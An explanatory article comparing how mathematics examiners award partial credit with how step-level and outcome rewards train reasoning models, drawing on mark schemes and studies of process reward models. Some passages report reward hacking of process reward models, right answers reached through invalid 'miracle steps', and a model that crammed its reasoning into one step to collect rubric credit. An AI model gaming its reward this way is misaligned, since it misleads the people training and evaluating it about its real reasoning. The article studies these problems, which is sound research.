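# What partial credit in mathematics marking can teach the design of step-level rewards for reasoning models

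## How examiners mark working and how models are rewarded for steps

Partial credit means marks for a solution that is not fully correct or complete. Mathematics examiners have long given it because a candidate can understand most of a problem and still reach the wrong answer. Researchers who train language models to write out long solutions now face a similar choice between rewarding only the final answer and rewarding the steps towards it as well.

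An exam measures what a candidate can already do, whereas a training reward changes the model, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned credit.

### Many small marks: school examinations

A mark scheme, or rubric, is the set of written rules that determine which features of a solution earn or lose marks. In Britain, exam boards set and mark the public examinations, and the people who write the questions also write the mark schemes. Suzanne Oates, who helps run assessment design at the English board AQA, explains in AQA's *Mission impossible* that schemes are needed because hundreds of examiners mark thousands of students, and the board cannot let each examiner award whatever marks feel right. AQA encourages its writers to draft the scheme before the question. *What comes first* (Oates, 2023) explains that otherwise a writer can easily produce a scheme that credits a wider range of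 knowledge than the question asked for.

AQA's examiners, most of them qualified teachers, mark more than seven million scripts in about 12 weeks each summer, according to AQA's *How exams work*. Before they start, they attend meetings on how to use the mark scheme. In England, one examiner typically marks many candidates' answers to the same question without knowing whose they are, according to the government's guide *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025). In Scotland, a marker instead marks each candidate's script as a whole, under Qualifications Scotland's general instructions for people marking on paper, *National Qualifications* (2026). Where there is a markers' meeting, the final wording of the scheme is settled there, and markers refer seriously doubtful scripts to a senior examiner.

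Examiners in this tradition award mathematics marks in very small units. Qualifications Scotland's *Mathematics Paper 1 (Non-calculator)* (2026), one paper of the Scottish Higher, carries 55 marks. A question on the tangent to a circle is worth four. The marking scheme, Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), gives one mark each for the circle's centre, the gradient of the radius, the perpendicular gradient and the equation of the tangent.

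A shorter question, from the lower-level National 5 course, will serve as an example for both exams and training. Qualifications Scotland's *N5 Mathematics Paper 1 2026 PCB* (2026) asked candidates to solve the inequality

x + 8 < 3(x − 2) + 20

for three marks. A candidate earns one mark for starting to process the right-hand side (3x − 6 + 20), one for collecting the terms (−2x < 6), and one for solving (x > −3). Now suppose a candidate forgets to multiply the 2 by the 3 and writes:

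x + 8 < 3x − 2 + 20
−2x < 10
x > −5

The first line is wrong, but the algebra after it is sound, including the reversal of the inequality sign when dividing by a negative number, which many pupils forget. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics National 5* (2026), the marking scheme for this paper, lists this as a common response and awards it two marks out of three. A candidate who writes only the correct answer, x > −3, gets no marks. Markers add marks for what the candidate has shown and never subtract any for errors, a rule that Qualifications Scotland calls positive marking.

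### Seven points per problem: olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world competition for school students, uses a much coarser scale. Contestants attempt six problems over two days, and each solution receives between 0 and 7 points, so a perfect total is 42, fewer marks than the single Scottish paper offers. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, partial progress can earn points, but full marks require a complete and correct proof. Coordinators supplied by the host country negotiate each score with the leader of the contestant's team, and a dispute can go as far as the Jury, the body of all team leaders.

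vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes this from the coordinators' side of the table. The coordinators solve the problem themselves and write the scheme before they see any scripts. For one problem of 2024, about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, they drew up eleven items, labelled A to K. Only two of them, worth one point each, mattered for almost all scripts, and most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7. On that problem, then, a contestant with one good idea and no proof went home with a seventh of the marks, while the Scottish candidate with a wrong answer kept two thirds.

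A scale on which most solutions score 0, 1 or 7 is close to right-or-wrong marking, which is how most reasoning models are trained.

### One reward for a whole solution

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model attempts a problem several times, and each complete solution is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the rollout's final answer, and is typically 1 if that answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to distribute credit, gives rollout lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. With an outcome reward, the model has to learn about all of these tokens from a single number.

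Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does this by comparison. For each question it samples a group of G rollouts, scores each one, and measures each score against the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the left-hand side, called the advantage, is the credit given to the token at position t of that rollout. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that token again in the same context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so every token of a solution gets the same credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.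 So when a single good step in the middle makes a solution succeed, training reinforces the preamble and filler as much as that step.

Suppose a model attempts the Scottish inequality four times, gets it right three times and makes the candidate's slip once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.43. Each token of the correct solutions gets an advantage of +0.58. Each token of the faulty one gets −1.73, including those in the second and third lines, for which the examiner gave full marks. If the model makes the slip in all four attempts, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

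The credit for a rollout therefore depends on the other rollouts in its group. With one correct attempt and three slips, the credit for each slip would be only −0.58. An examiner's mark does not depend on other candidates' work, but grades partly do, because the English exam boards shift their grade boundaries from year to year to allow for harder and easier papers. Subtracting the group's mean similarly allows for a hard question, but does so before the model learns from the result.

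Such a blunt signal works because helpful steps are more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so their net credit over many samples should be positive. But it discards much of the information about which steps in failed rollouts were correct. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect rollouts from training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. The steps before the first error, or the correct prefix, made up 34% of the solution on average.

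### Judging the steps

Process supervision trains a model using judgements of the individual steps in a solution. Researchers choose how to divide the text into steps, often treating each line as one. Since nobody can mark every rollout by hand, researchers usually collect a limited set of judgements and train a second model on them. This process reward model (PRM) then scores the steps of new solutions.

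Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of step-level and outcome rewards in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, they measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step, which they called trace error. One of their models learned by imitating human-written solutions. Another learned from final answers alone. The researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained the model on those with the correct answer, and repeated the cycle.

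The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% for the imitator and 23.5% for the answer-trained model. Their reasoning differed more, with trace errors of 11.4% and 19.8% respectively. In a problem about a man who uses six face masks a day, the answer-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct total of 12, so an outcome reward gives its solution full credit.

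Using reward models to pick the best of many samples lowered all these figures, but the gap in reasoning remained. Trace error was 12.4% for the model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for one trained against a PRM. It was a surprisingly low 5.5% when Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, then trained the solver against its scores. This reward model's judgements agreed more with human labels of the steps (85%) than with the outcome labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers suspected that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. The trace errors are rough, and the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both human raters had to find a mistake or only one.

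About six months later, an OpenAI team repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for doubtful cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but that their current PRM rated highly, because they expected it to learn the most from these.

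Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by having it choose the best of many sampled solutions. The process reward model (PRM) chose correct solutions for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, well above the result for a reward model trained on outcomes. On 234 questions from recent American school and competition exams, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. The two reward models had been trained on quite different data, which makes these results harder to interpret, so the team also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of label. In that experiment, the large PRM supplied the labels in place of humans, and process supervision gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues thought the amount of labelling explained why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference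 in final answers.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" is often cited in favour of rewarding steps, but it did not train the model that wrote the solutions against its process reward model (PRM). It used the PRM to rank finished solutions, much as an exam board uses an examiner. It left open whether training against the PRM would make the model better at solving problems.

Training a model on step scores requires another rule to convert them into credit for tokens. *DeepSeekMath* gives one alongside the formula above. It normalises all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later step. The credit for a token in the second line of the faulty solution would then exclude the first line's low score, which the uniform rule would include.

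That still leaves open what the second line's score should be. The labelling practices of 2022 and 2023 gave different answers, and neither matches the examiner's:

| Line of the faulty solution | Exam mark | GRPO credit per token (other three attempts correct) | Label under the rules of Uesato and colleagues | Label under the rules of Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 8 < 3x − 2 + 20 | 0 | −1.73 | incorrect | negative |
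| −2x < 10 | 1 | −1.73 | incorrect | none |
| x > −5 | 1 | −1.73 | incorrect | none |

Uesato and colleagues counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling there. But anyone designing a mark scheme or a step-level reward must decide how to divide the working into units, which units deserve credit, whether to credit a valid step that depends on an earlier mistake, and how much the final answer is worth by itself.

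### Step-level reward in 2026

The outcome reward has become the default for problems with a checkable answer. Zhang traces this to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to produce long chains of reasoning through GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no PRM. Step-level reward is still used as a supplement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, finds learned rewards useful when a correct response may take an unexpected form, or when the outcome gives little information about where the reasoning failed.

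The main worry about PRMs is that a solver trained against their scores can exploit their errors, which raises the reward without improving the reasoning. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *VeriGate* (2026) cites it as a reason not to make PRM scores the primary reward. An answer checker is harder to exploit, but it doesn't assess the steps.

Human labels like those in PRM800K are also expensive, and researchers have found ways to do without them. One way is to have a model continue a partial solution many times and score the latest step by the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. The faulty first line of the inequality would score close to zero under this method, unless the model went back and corrected it in the continuations. A system called PRIME derives its step rewards from outcome labels alone.

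Researchers are still interested in finer credit. Zhang counts 56 methods for distributing credit published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 21 concern reasoning and most of the others concern agents that act over many turns. Several recent designs for reasoning deliberately limit how they use judgements of steps. Posterior GRPO, a method for training models to write code, adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning only when the finished program is correct. Liu and colleagues use a PRM only on solutions that have already failed, and only to find the first wrong step, so that the steps before it can keep some credit. This would not help the Scottish candidate, whose first line is wrong.

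## Credit for the method and credit for the answer

English exam boards put a letter beside each mark in a mathematics mark scheme to show what earns it. Pearson's *General Marking Guidance*, which applies to A levels (England's school-leaving exams), uses M for method marks, which candidates earn by "knowing a method and attempting to apply it". A is for accuracy marks, which reward a correct result only if the candidate has earned the related method mark. B is for independent marks, which reward a correct result whatever the method.

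AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) defines the method mark a little differently, as credit for "a correct method which could lead to a correct answer". In one of its examples, pupils form the equation 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7) and solve it to get d = −29. Writing either side earns a method mark, expanding the brackets correctly earns another, and −29 earns the accuracy mark. A pupil who expands correctly but slips and answers −41 gets two marks. A pupil who writes 16d − 5 = 15d − 35 and answers −30 gets one. The −30 follows from the faulty equation, but this scheme offers no follow-through credit.

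Let m be 1 if the method earns its mark and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. For a question with one method mark and one accuracy mark, the score is m + ma if the accuracy mark depends on the method mark, and m + a if the two are independent. An outcome reward is just a. The three formulas rank solutions differently when only the method or only the answer is correct.

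### A right answer with no working

If a pupil writes only −29, AQA gives all three marks, because the answer implies the method. The same pupil would get nothing if the question said "show that", "prove that" or "you must show your working". Pearson (2024) is stricter at A level. A bare answer sometimes implies the method on questions worth one or two marks, but longer questions need enough working to show it.

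Qualifications Scotland has the opposite default and gives a bare answer no marks unless the scheme makes an exception. The 2026 Higher paper has a few exceptions. A candidate who completes the square correctly with no working gets two marks out of three, and can get the third by expanding the result to check it. In another question, the bare coordinates of a point earn both marks, but the same numbers written as a column vector earn only one.

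These rules differ in how far they treat a correct answer as evidence of a valid method. A pupil in an exam hall is unlikely to guess −29, but a language model may have seen the question and its answer during training. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, using a small model that they had trained with an outcome reward. They made it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. One set was AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time.

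Although having the answer among 64 candidates is not the same as knowing it, the result weakens the case for inferring a model's method from its answer, an inference that every outcome reward relies on.

### A right answer from invalid working

In another question on the Higher paper, candidates must solve log₂ x + log₂(x + 2) = 3 for four marks. The standard solution combines the logarithms, rewrites the equation as x(x + 2) = 2³, and solves x² + 2x − 8 = 0 to get x = 2. One of the common responses in the marking instructions has log₂(x(x + 2)) = 2³, then drops the logarithm and writes x(x + 2) = 8. The two mistakes cancel, and the candidate gets the right quadratic and its roots. Qualifications Scotland gives this response one mark. A candidate who works validly but thinks that 2³ is 6 ends with the wrong answer, x = −1 + √7, and gets three marks.

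Pearson labels marks that need this protection "correct solution only", which means the candidate must have made no errors in that part of the question.

Models trained on outcomes often reach right answers through invalid working. Four annotators working with Mang and colleagues read such solutions and sorted the flaws into six types. The most frequent, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In 22 cases a faulty method happened to give the right number, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 the model tested a few values and declared a general rule, and in another 21 it wrote some confused working and then gave the correct expression without deriving it. The researchers call this last type a miracle step. They suspect the model recalled these answers from memory, because it could produce the answer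 without reasoning for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other types, though they accept that this is only a correlation.

Two larger models from 2025 also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by unsound means, GPT-5 did so in 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. Choosing the questions this way makes the rates higher than they would be on an ordinary test.

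Mang and colleagues then trained the small model again, replacing the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, based on a rubric for each problem. They measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem had both a right answer and sound working. This rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that made no difference to the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer and more detailed working. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the reward model and judged the final solutions. A manual check found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

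### What a step score can measure

A reward for individual steps needs a definition of a good step, and researchers have used at least three.

The most obvious criterion is validity, meaning whether the step is correct given the question and the lines before it. The human raters in the 2022 and 2023 studies mostly judged validity.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, instead defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". This can be called the step's prospects. To estimate it, they compared the answers a₁, …, a_N from N model-written continuations with the correct answer a\*, a procedure known as Monte Carlo estimation:

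$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

Hard labels from four continuations matched the researchers' manual labels on 86% of 160 grade-school steps. Agreement fell with more continuations, probably because more attempts give a bad step more chances to be followed by a correct answer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with a PRM based on hard labels still raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for a reward model that scored only the whole solution. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the PRM and to 31.3% with the whole-solution reward model.

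Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, objected that prospects mix up the step with the position it started from. Suppose a search procedure extends several partial solutions and keeps the ones with the best prospects. It may keep a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and throw out one that raised it by 0.20 from a poor position. They therefore proposed rewarding progress, the change in the chance of success:

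$$A_h = Q_h - Q_{h-1}$$

Here Q_h is the chance of reaching the right answer after step h.

The chance of success depends on which model continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues showed that if the model in training also measures the progress, the extra reward has no effect on the update, because ordinary reinforcement learning already makes this comparison. They instead measured progress with a separate model, called the prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any position and a very weak one from almost none, so both give progress scores near zero. Some provers weaker than the model in training still helped it. With Google's Gemma 2 models, adding progress to the outcome reward improved accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over an outcome reward model, and training took about a fifth or a sixth as many samples to match that model's accuracy.

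Unlike exam marks, the progress scores for a whole solution add up to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the chance of success at the start, because the intermediate values cancel. A solution with a wrong answer therefore has total progress of zero or less, however much sound work it contains.

The table compares the measures on three steps. The first two start from the inequality x + 8 < 3(x − 2) + 20, and the last is the step in which the Scottish candidate drops the logarithm. The chances of success are invented figures for a fairly weak solver.

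| Step | Valid? | Chance before | Prospects (chance after) | Progress | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the bracket: x + 8 < 3x − 6 + 20 | yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 1 |
| Multiply by −1: −x − 8 > −3(x − 2) − 20 | yes | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Go from log₂(x(x + 2)) = 2³ to x(x + 2) = 8 | no | 0.30 | 0.95 | +0.65 | 0 |

The three measures give different scores for multiplying by −1. The step is valid, so a validity score gives it full credit. It also adds minus signs to the inequality, so this solver now finishes correctly only half the time. The soft label therefore gives half credit, and the progress score is negative. A hard label from eight continuations would almost certainly be 1, since the chance that all eight fail is 0.4%. For a solver that never makes sign errors, the prospects would be 1 and the progress zero.

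AQA's method mark, for a "correct method which could lead to a correct answer", is closer to validity than to the hard label, with the extra condition that the step could lead to the answer. The wording sounds most like the hard label, since one possible route to the answer is enough. But the method must also be correct, and an examiner considers where the pupil's own method would lead if carried out properly, whereas a model continuing the solution can abandon the method or make a second mistake that cancels the first. Like progress, the method mark does not reward restating the question, but an examiner does not deduct marks for an awkward detour.

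Setlur and colleagues reject validity as the main target because they think step rewards should serve final accuracy. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. This is reasonable if only the answer matters. But a miracle step raises the chance of success from low to nearly certain, so both prospects and progress would reward it highly. Both measures share this weakness with the outcome reward because they are calculated from outcomes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a PRM partly on final answers, using data already filtered by a language model to reduce the number of cases in which the answer and the working disagree.

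### Scoring different errors separately

Examiners also distinguish between kinds of error. In Pearson's mechanics papers, leaving out g, the acceleration due to gravity, when resolving forces is an accuracy error, so the student keeps the method mark, whereas leaving out the mass is a method error.

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, built a PRM that makes a similar separation along different lines. It first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error, such as bad arithmetic or a misused formula, and whether it is inconsistent with the question or earlier steps. It then uses those two predictions to score whether the step is both free of error and a good way forward. For training, they reused the labels in PRM800K. They treated a positive step as passing all three tests and a neutral one as free of error but not the best way forward. For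 negative steps, they used a language model to label which tests the step failed.

An examiner would want to split the category of mathematical errors further, because it groups multiplication slips with use of the wrong formula. Even so, separating mathematical errors from other errors seems to help the PRM find mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, the PRM scored 69.5, compared with 67.0 when it predicted only whether there was any error and 67.6 when it predicted the final score directly. Another PRM, trained on more than three times as much data, scored 73.5.

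Pala and colleagues also used the PRM to choose each step while another model solved problems. Average accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 45.4% without the two error types, but nearly all of the difference comes from two problems on one small competition set and four on another. They did not use the PRM as a training reward.

### Rewarding the steps and the answer together

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first measured how often an ordinary reward for the whole solution misjudges individual steps. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had a language model judge every step. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would share the reward. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right but would share the penalty. Half of the solutions with right answers (194 of 388) contained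 at least one wrong step.

The judge was instructed to assume the earlier steps were correct, so the 49.9% includes sound work after a mistake as well as before it. The judge also probably missed some errors, because it passed every step in 18 solutions whose final answers were wrong.

For training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each of about 16,500 problems by comparing correct and flawed solutions. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Its rubric has three items for expected steps: multiplying the equations to get 12, expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracting 2 to get 10. A "pitfall" item covers forgetting the 2, and a "bonus" item rewards solving the problem without finding x and y. A judge model decides which items apply to a solution and which step each belongs to. The expected steps share a total of 0.8 points, so each is worth about 0.27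 here. Forgetting the 2 loses a full point, whereas a Scottish marker would not deduct for the error.

The credit for the token at position t in step k of rollout i is

$$\hat{A}_{i}^{(t)} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(d_k)}{\mathrm{std}(d_k)}$$

where r_i is the outcome reward (nine tenths for the right answer and one tenth for the format) and d_{k,i} is the rubric score of the step. The first term is the familiar credit from GRPO. The second compares the step with steps of the same number in the other rollouts, even though the second step of one solution may do the work of the third in another.

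Suppose four rollouts all multiply the equations correctly in step 1, but one forgets the 2 in step 2 and answers 12. The outcome term is −1.73 for every token of that rollout. Its rubric term in step 2 is also −1.73, ignoring the bonus, so the faulty step gets −3.46 in total. In step 1 all four rollouts have the same rubric score, so the rubric term is zero and the correct multiplication still gets −1.73. The method penalizes the faulty step more, but a step that every rollout gets right still receives the full outcome penalty in a rollout whose final answer is wrong.

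The two terms also make the answer mark independent of the method marks. A solution that reaches the right answer by invalid working still gets the full outcome reward and loses credit only for the steps that are marked wrong under the rubric. In the earlier formulas, this is m + a, whereas an exam board would usually award m + ma.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems, with these average accuracies:

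| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO, a later training method with an outcome reward | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Step-wise rubric rewards | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The last two rows use the same rubrics and judge, so the gain of about three points comes from attaching the scores to steps. The researchers report that problems with longer solutions benefit most. That holds for the 8B model, whose accuracy rose by 5.8 points on AIME 2025 and did not change on Minerva, the set with the shortest solutions. But the 32B model's accuracy rose by 6.6 points on Minerva and by only 0.8 on AIME 2025.

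They also report a faithful reasoning rate, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps. On AIME 2025 this was 34.5% (10 of 29 solutions) for the whole-solution rubric and 46.7% (14 of 30) for the step-wise one. All 14 right answers from the step-wise model had entirely correct working, but so did all four from the untrained model, which had done much worse in the audit. There are too few solutions to show that step-wise rewards make reasoning more faithful.

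The evidence on looping is better, with 960 solutions per model. Xie and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, went back to step 1, repeated step headings or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs. The model trained with the whole-solution rubric looped in 48.1% of its solutions, and the model trained with the step-wise rubric looped in 26.5%. Among solutions that did not loop, the two models were about equally accurate, at 53.4% and 52.8%. Much of the gain on this test may therefore come from reducing looping rather than improving the model's mathematics.

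The researchers say that separating the two terms removes the incentive to exploit the rubric, but their own ablations, which removed one component at a time, suggest otherwise. Merging the terms into one reward lowered accuracy by only half a point, to 72.1%. When the terms were kept separate but each step was no longer compared across rollouts, the model learned to put all its reasoning into a single step, which received all the rubric credit, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

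The rubric's content mattered less. The step-wise method still averaged between 70.9% and 72.0% when the rubric had only the expected steps, only the pitfalls or only the bonuses, and each time it beat whole-solution scoring based on the same items. The bonus-only result is the oddest, because about a third of the problems had no bonus items.

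## Writing a mark scheme: detail, milestones and unexpected methods

In the step-wise experiments, GPT-5 wrote each rubric by comparing correct and flawed solutions. Olympiad organisers begin similarly, but they also test the draft on real scripts and leave the strangest cases to one person. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) describes the procedure at the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), where each problem's captain writes its mark scheme.

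The captain first tries to solve the problem, then reads the official solutions and any student solutions. For each solution, the captain writes items for the main milestones, weaker versions of them, claims that students might guess without proof, and mistakes likely to appear in otherwise complete work. The captain then tries the items on a few randomly chosen scripts, adds what is missing, and settles the points with the other markers, since the schemes for all six problems should be about equally generous. Contestants sit the papers at the weekend, and the scheme has to be ready by the following Friday.

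Chen advises captains that a mark scheme only needs to cover normal scripts, so they should not aim for a "deterministic algorithm" that can score every script. Markers send entirely different solutions and outlandish mistakes to the captain, who judges them all and can therefore mark them consistently. Scottish markers also have to ask their team leader about any response that the marking instructions do not cover.

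During training, no person decides the unusual cases. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with olympiad-style schemes and sampled 1,024 proofs for each batch of 64 problems. With that many proofs to mark, a model grader has to decide the unusual cases too, so the wording of the scheme matters more than it does in an exam.

### Methods that nobody foresaw

The Scottish marking instructions have two columns, a generic scheme that gives the reason for each mark and an illustrative scheme that shows what the working usually looks like. Qualifications Scotland tells markers to generally use the illustrative scheme, and to use the generic one only when the illustrative scheme does not cover the candidate's method. Candidates may use any mathematically correct method unless the question specifies or excludes one.

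In one Higher question, for example, candidates must find a point G on the line through two known points D and F, where G lies beyond F and DF and FG are in the ratio 3 to 4. In the generic scheme, the first mark is for interpreting the ratio and the second for finding the coordinates. The illustrative scheme shows three ways of earning them: writing out the vectors (3, −6, 9) and (4, −8, 12), stating that FG is 4/3 of DF, or using a standard result called the section formula. Among the common responses, one candidate rearranges position vectors to get 3g = 7f − 4d and another steps out from point to point, and both get full marks. If a candidate uses yet another method, the marker can still check whether they interpreted the ratio.

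A step-level reward needs the same pairing. Suppose a model solves the inequality from the earlier example, x + 8 < 3(x − 2) + 20, by writing u for x − 2. It gets u + 10 < 3u + 20, then u > −5 and x > −3, without ever expanding the bracket. A judge looking for the line 3x − 6 + 20 would find nothing to credit. The judge could give the mark if the rubric also included the purpose of the mark, which is to reward dealing with the bracket.

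Olympiad solutions often differ too much for a single list of items, so Chen recommends a separate scheme for each class of approach. Markers score a script under each scheme and take the highest total, never adding items from different approaches. In a 2021 USEMO problem, contestants had to find all n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors. One official solution factorises 2ⁿ − 1 and shows that one of the factors is a square, while the other counts prime factors. Each solution has its own milestones, worth two and three points out of seven.

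The marking scheme of the International Mathematics Competition for University Students, IMC (2026), takes more care to give different approaches equal value. One problem concerns the smallest possible area of a region. The geometric scheme gives four of the ten points for proving that the region contains a trapezium or an hourglass shape. The integral scheme gives the same four points for the corresponding argument about horizontal slices, with one for the claim, two for its proof and one for the resulting integral.

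### Naming a theorem and using it

Chen warns against items such as "1 point for mentioning Z theorem". The item should instead require the student to apply the theorem to a particular object and draw a particular conclusion, so that nobody earns points by listing buzzwords.

In another IMC problem, candidates must prove that for any finite set of points in the plane, some infinite chessboard with squares of side less than 1 has all the points inside white squares. The official solution uses Dirichlet's approximation theorem, which concerns how well fractions with a common denominator can approximate several numbers at once. Markers give no points for merely mentioning this theorem, the related theorem of Kronecker, or the phrase "simultaneous approximation". But a candidate who uses Kronecker's theorem to solve the case where the relevant coordinates are linearly independent over the rationals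 gets two points out of ten.

The scheme for the area problem is more lenient. A candidate with no other points can get one for "an inspiring picture", and unlabelled drawings of an hourglass and a trapezium on the same page are enough. This does little harm in an exam because candidates do not know about it. If the same item were a training reward, a model that happened to describe the two shapes would become more likely to describe them again, whether or not it knew how to use them.

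### Schemes for model graders

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had a language model write mark schemes for olympiad problems and measured how much the schemes helped a model grader. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO and the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem. Three experts with competition experience marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The mean mark was 2.38 and the median was 1.

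The researchers based their prompts for writing mark schemes on Chen's guidance. The model had to list checkpoints worth seven points in total, work that earns no points, and deductions. At least four points had to go to the main idea and no more than three to routine work, and the researchers warned the model against splitting routine algebra into three or more one-point items. If there were several approaches, each got its own chain of checkpoints.

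Two experts rated the schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 meant as good as an expert human grader's. They compared schemes by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 18 problems and preferred Gemini's. They also compared schemes for 36 problems, written from prompts with and without example schemes, and slightly preferred those written without examples. Both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes at least a 2. In the finished dataset, they considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

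Their most serious complaint was that many of the schemes gave points for simply stating a lemma, definition or formula. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution step by step. For a 2024 USEMO problem, Chen's scheme gave partial credit according to the strength of the bound a student proved, whereas the model's schemes gave it for steps along the official route, so a student who proved a weaker bound by another method would do better under Chen's. The experts who marked the proofs therefore treated each scheme as a reference and could credit other valid approaches.

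Ma and colleagues then asked six models to mark the proofs with different materials. The table gives the average distance from the expert mark, in points out of seven.

| Grader | Scheme and reference solution | Scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.069 | 1.330 | 1.680 |
| GPT-5 | 1.055 | 1.018 | 1.400 | 1.708 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.142 | 1.910 | 2.107 |
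| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.234 | 1.504 | 1.914 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.298 | 2.736 | 2.842 |
| GPT-4o | 2.197 | 1.827 | 2.371 | 3.001 |

The scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. o3 did best with both, while the other five did slightly better with the scheme alone. With neither, all six were too generous, and o3 overmarked by 0.92 points on average. It overmarked poor proofs most, by an average of 1.7 points for those that scored 0 to 2. With neither the scheme nor the solution, it called one Putnam proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7, but with both it found a fatal flaw and gave it 1. In the 20 cases where the materials changed o3's mark most, 80% of the proofs combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental errors.

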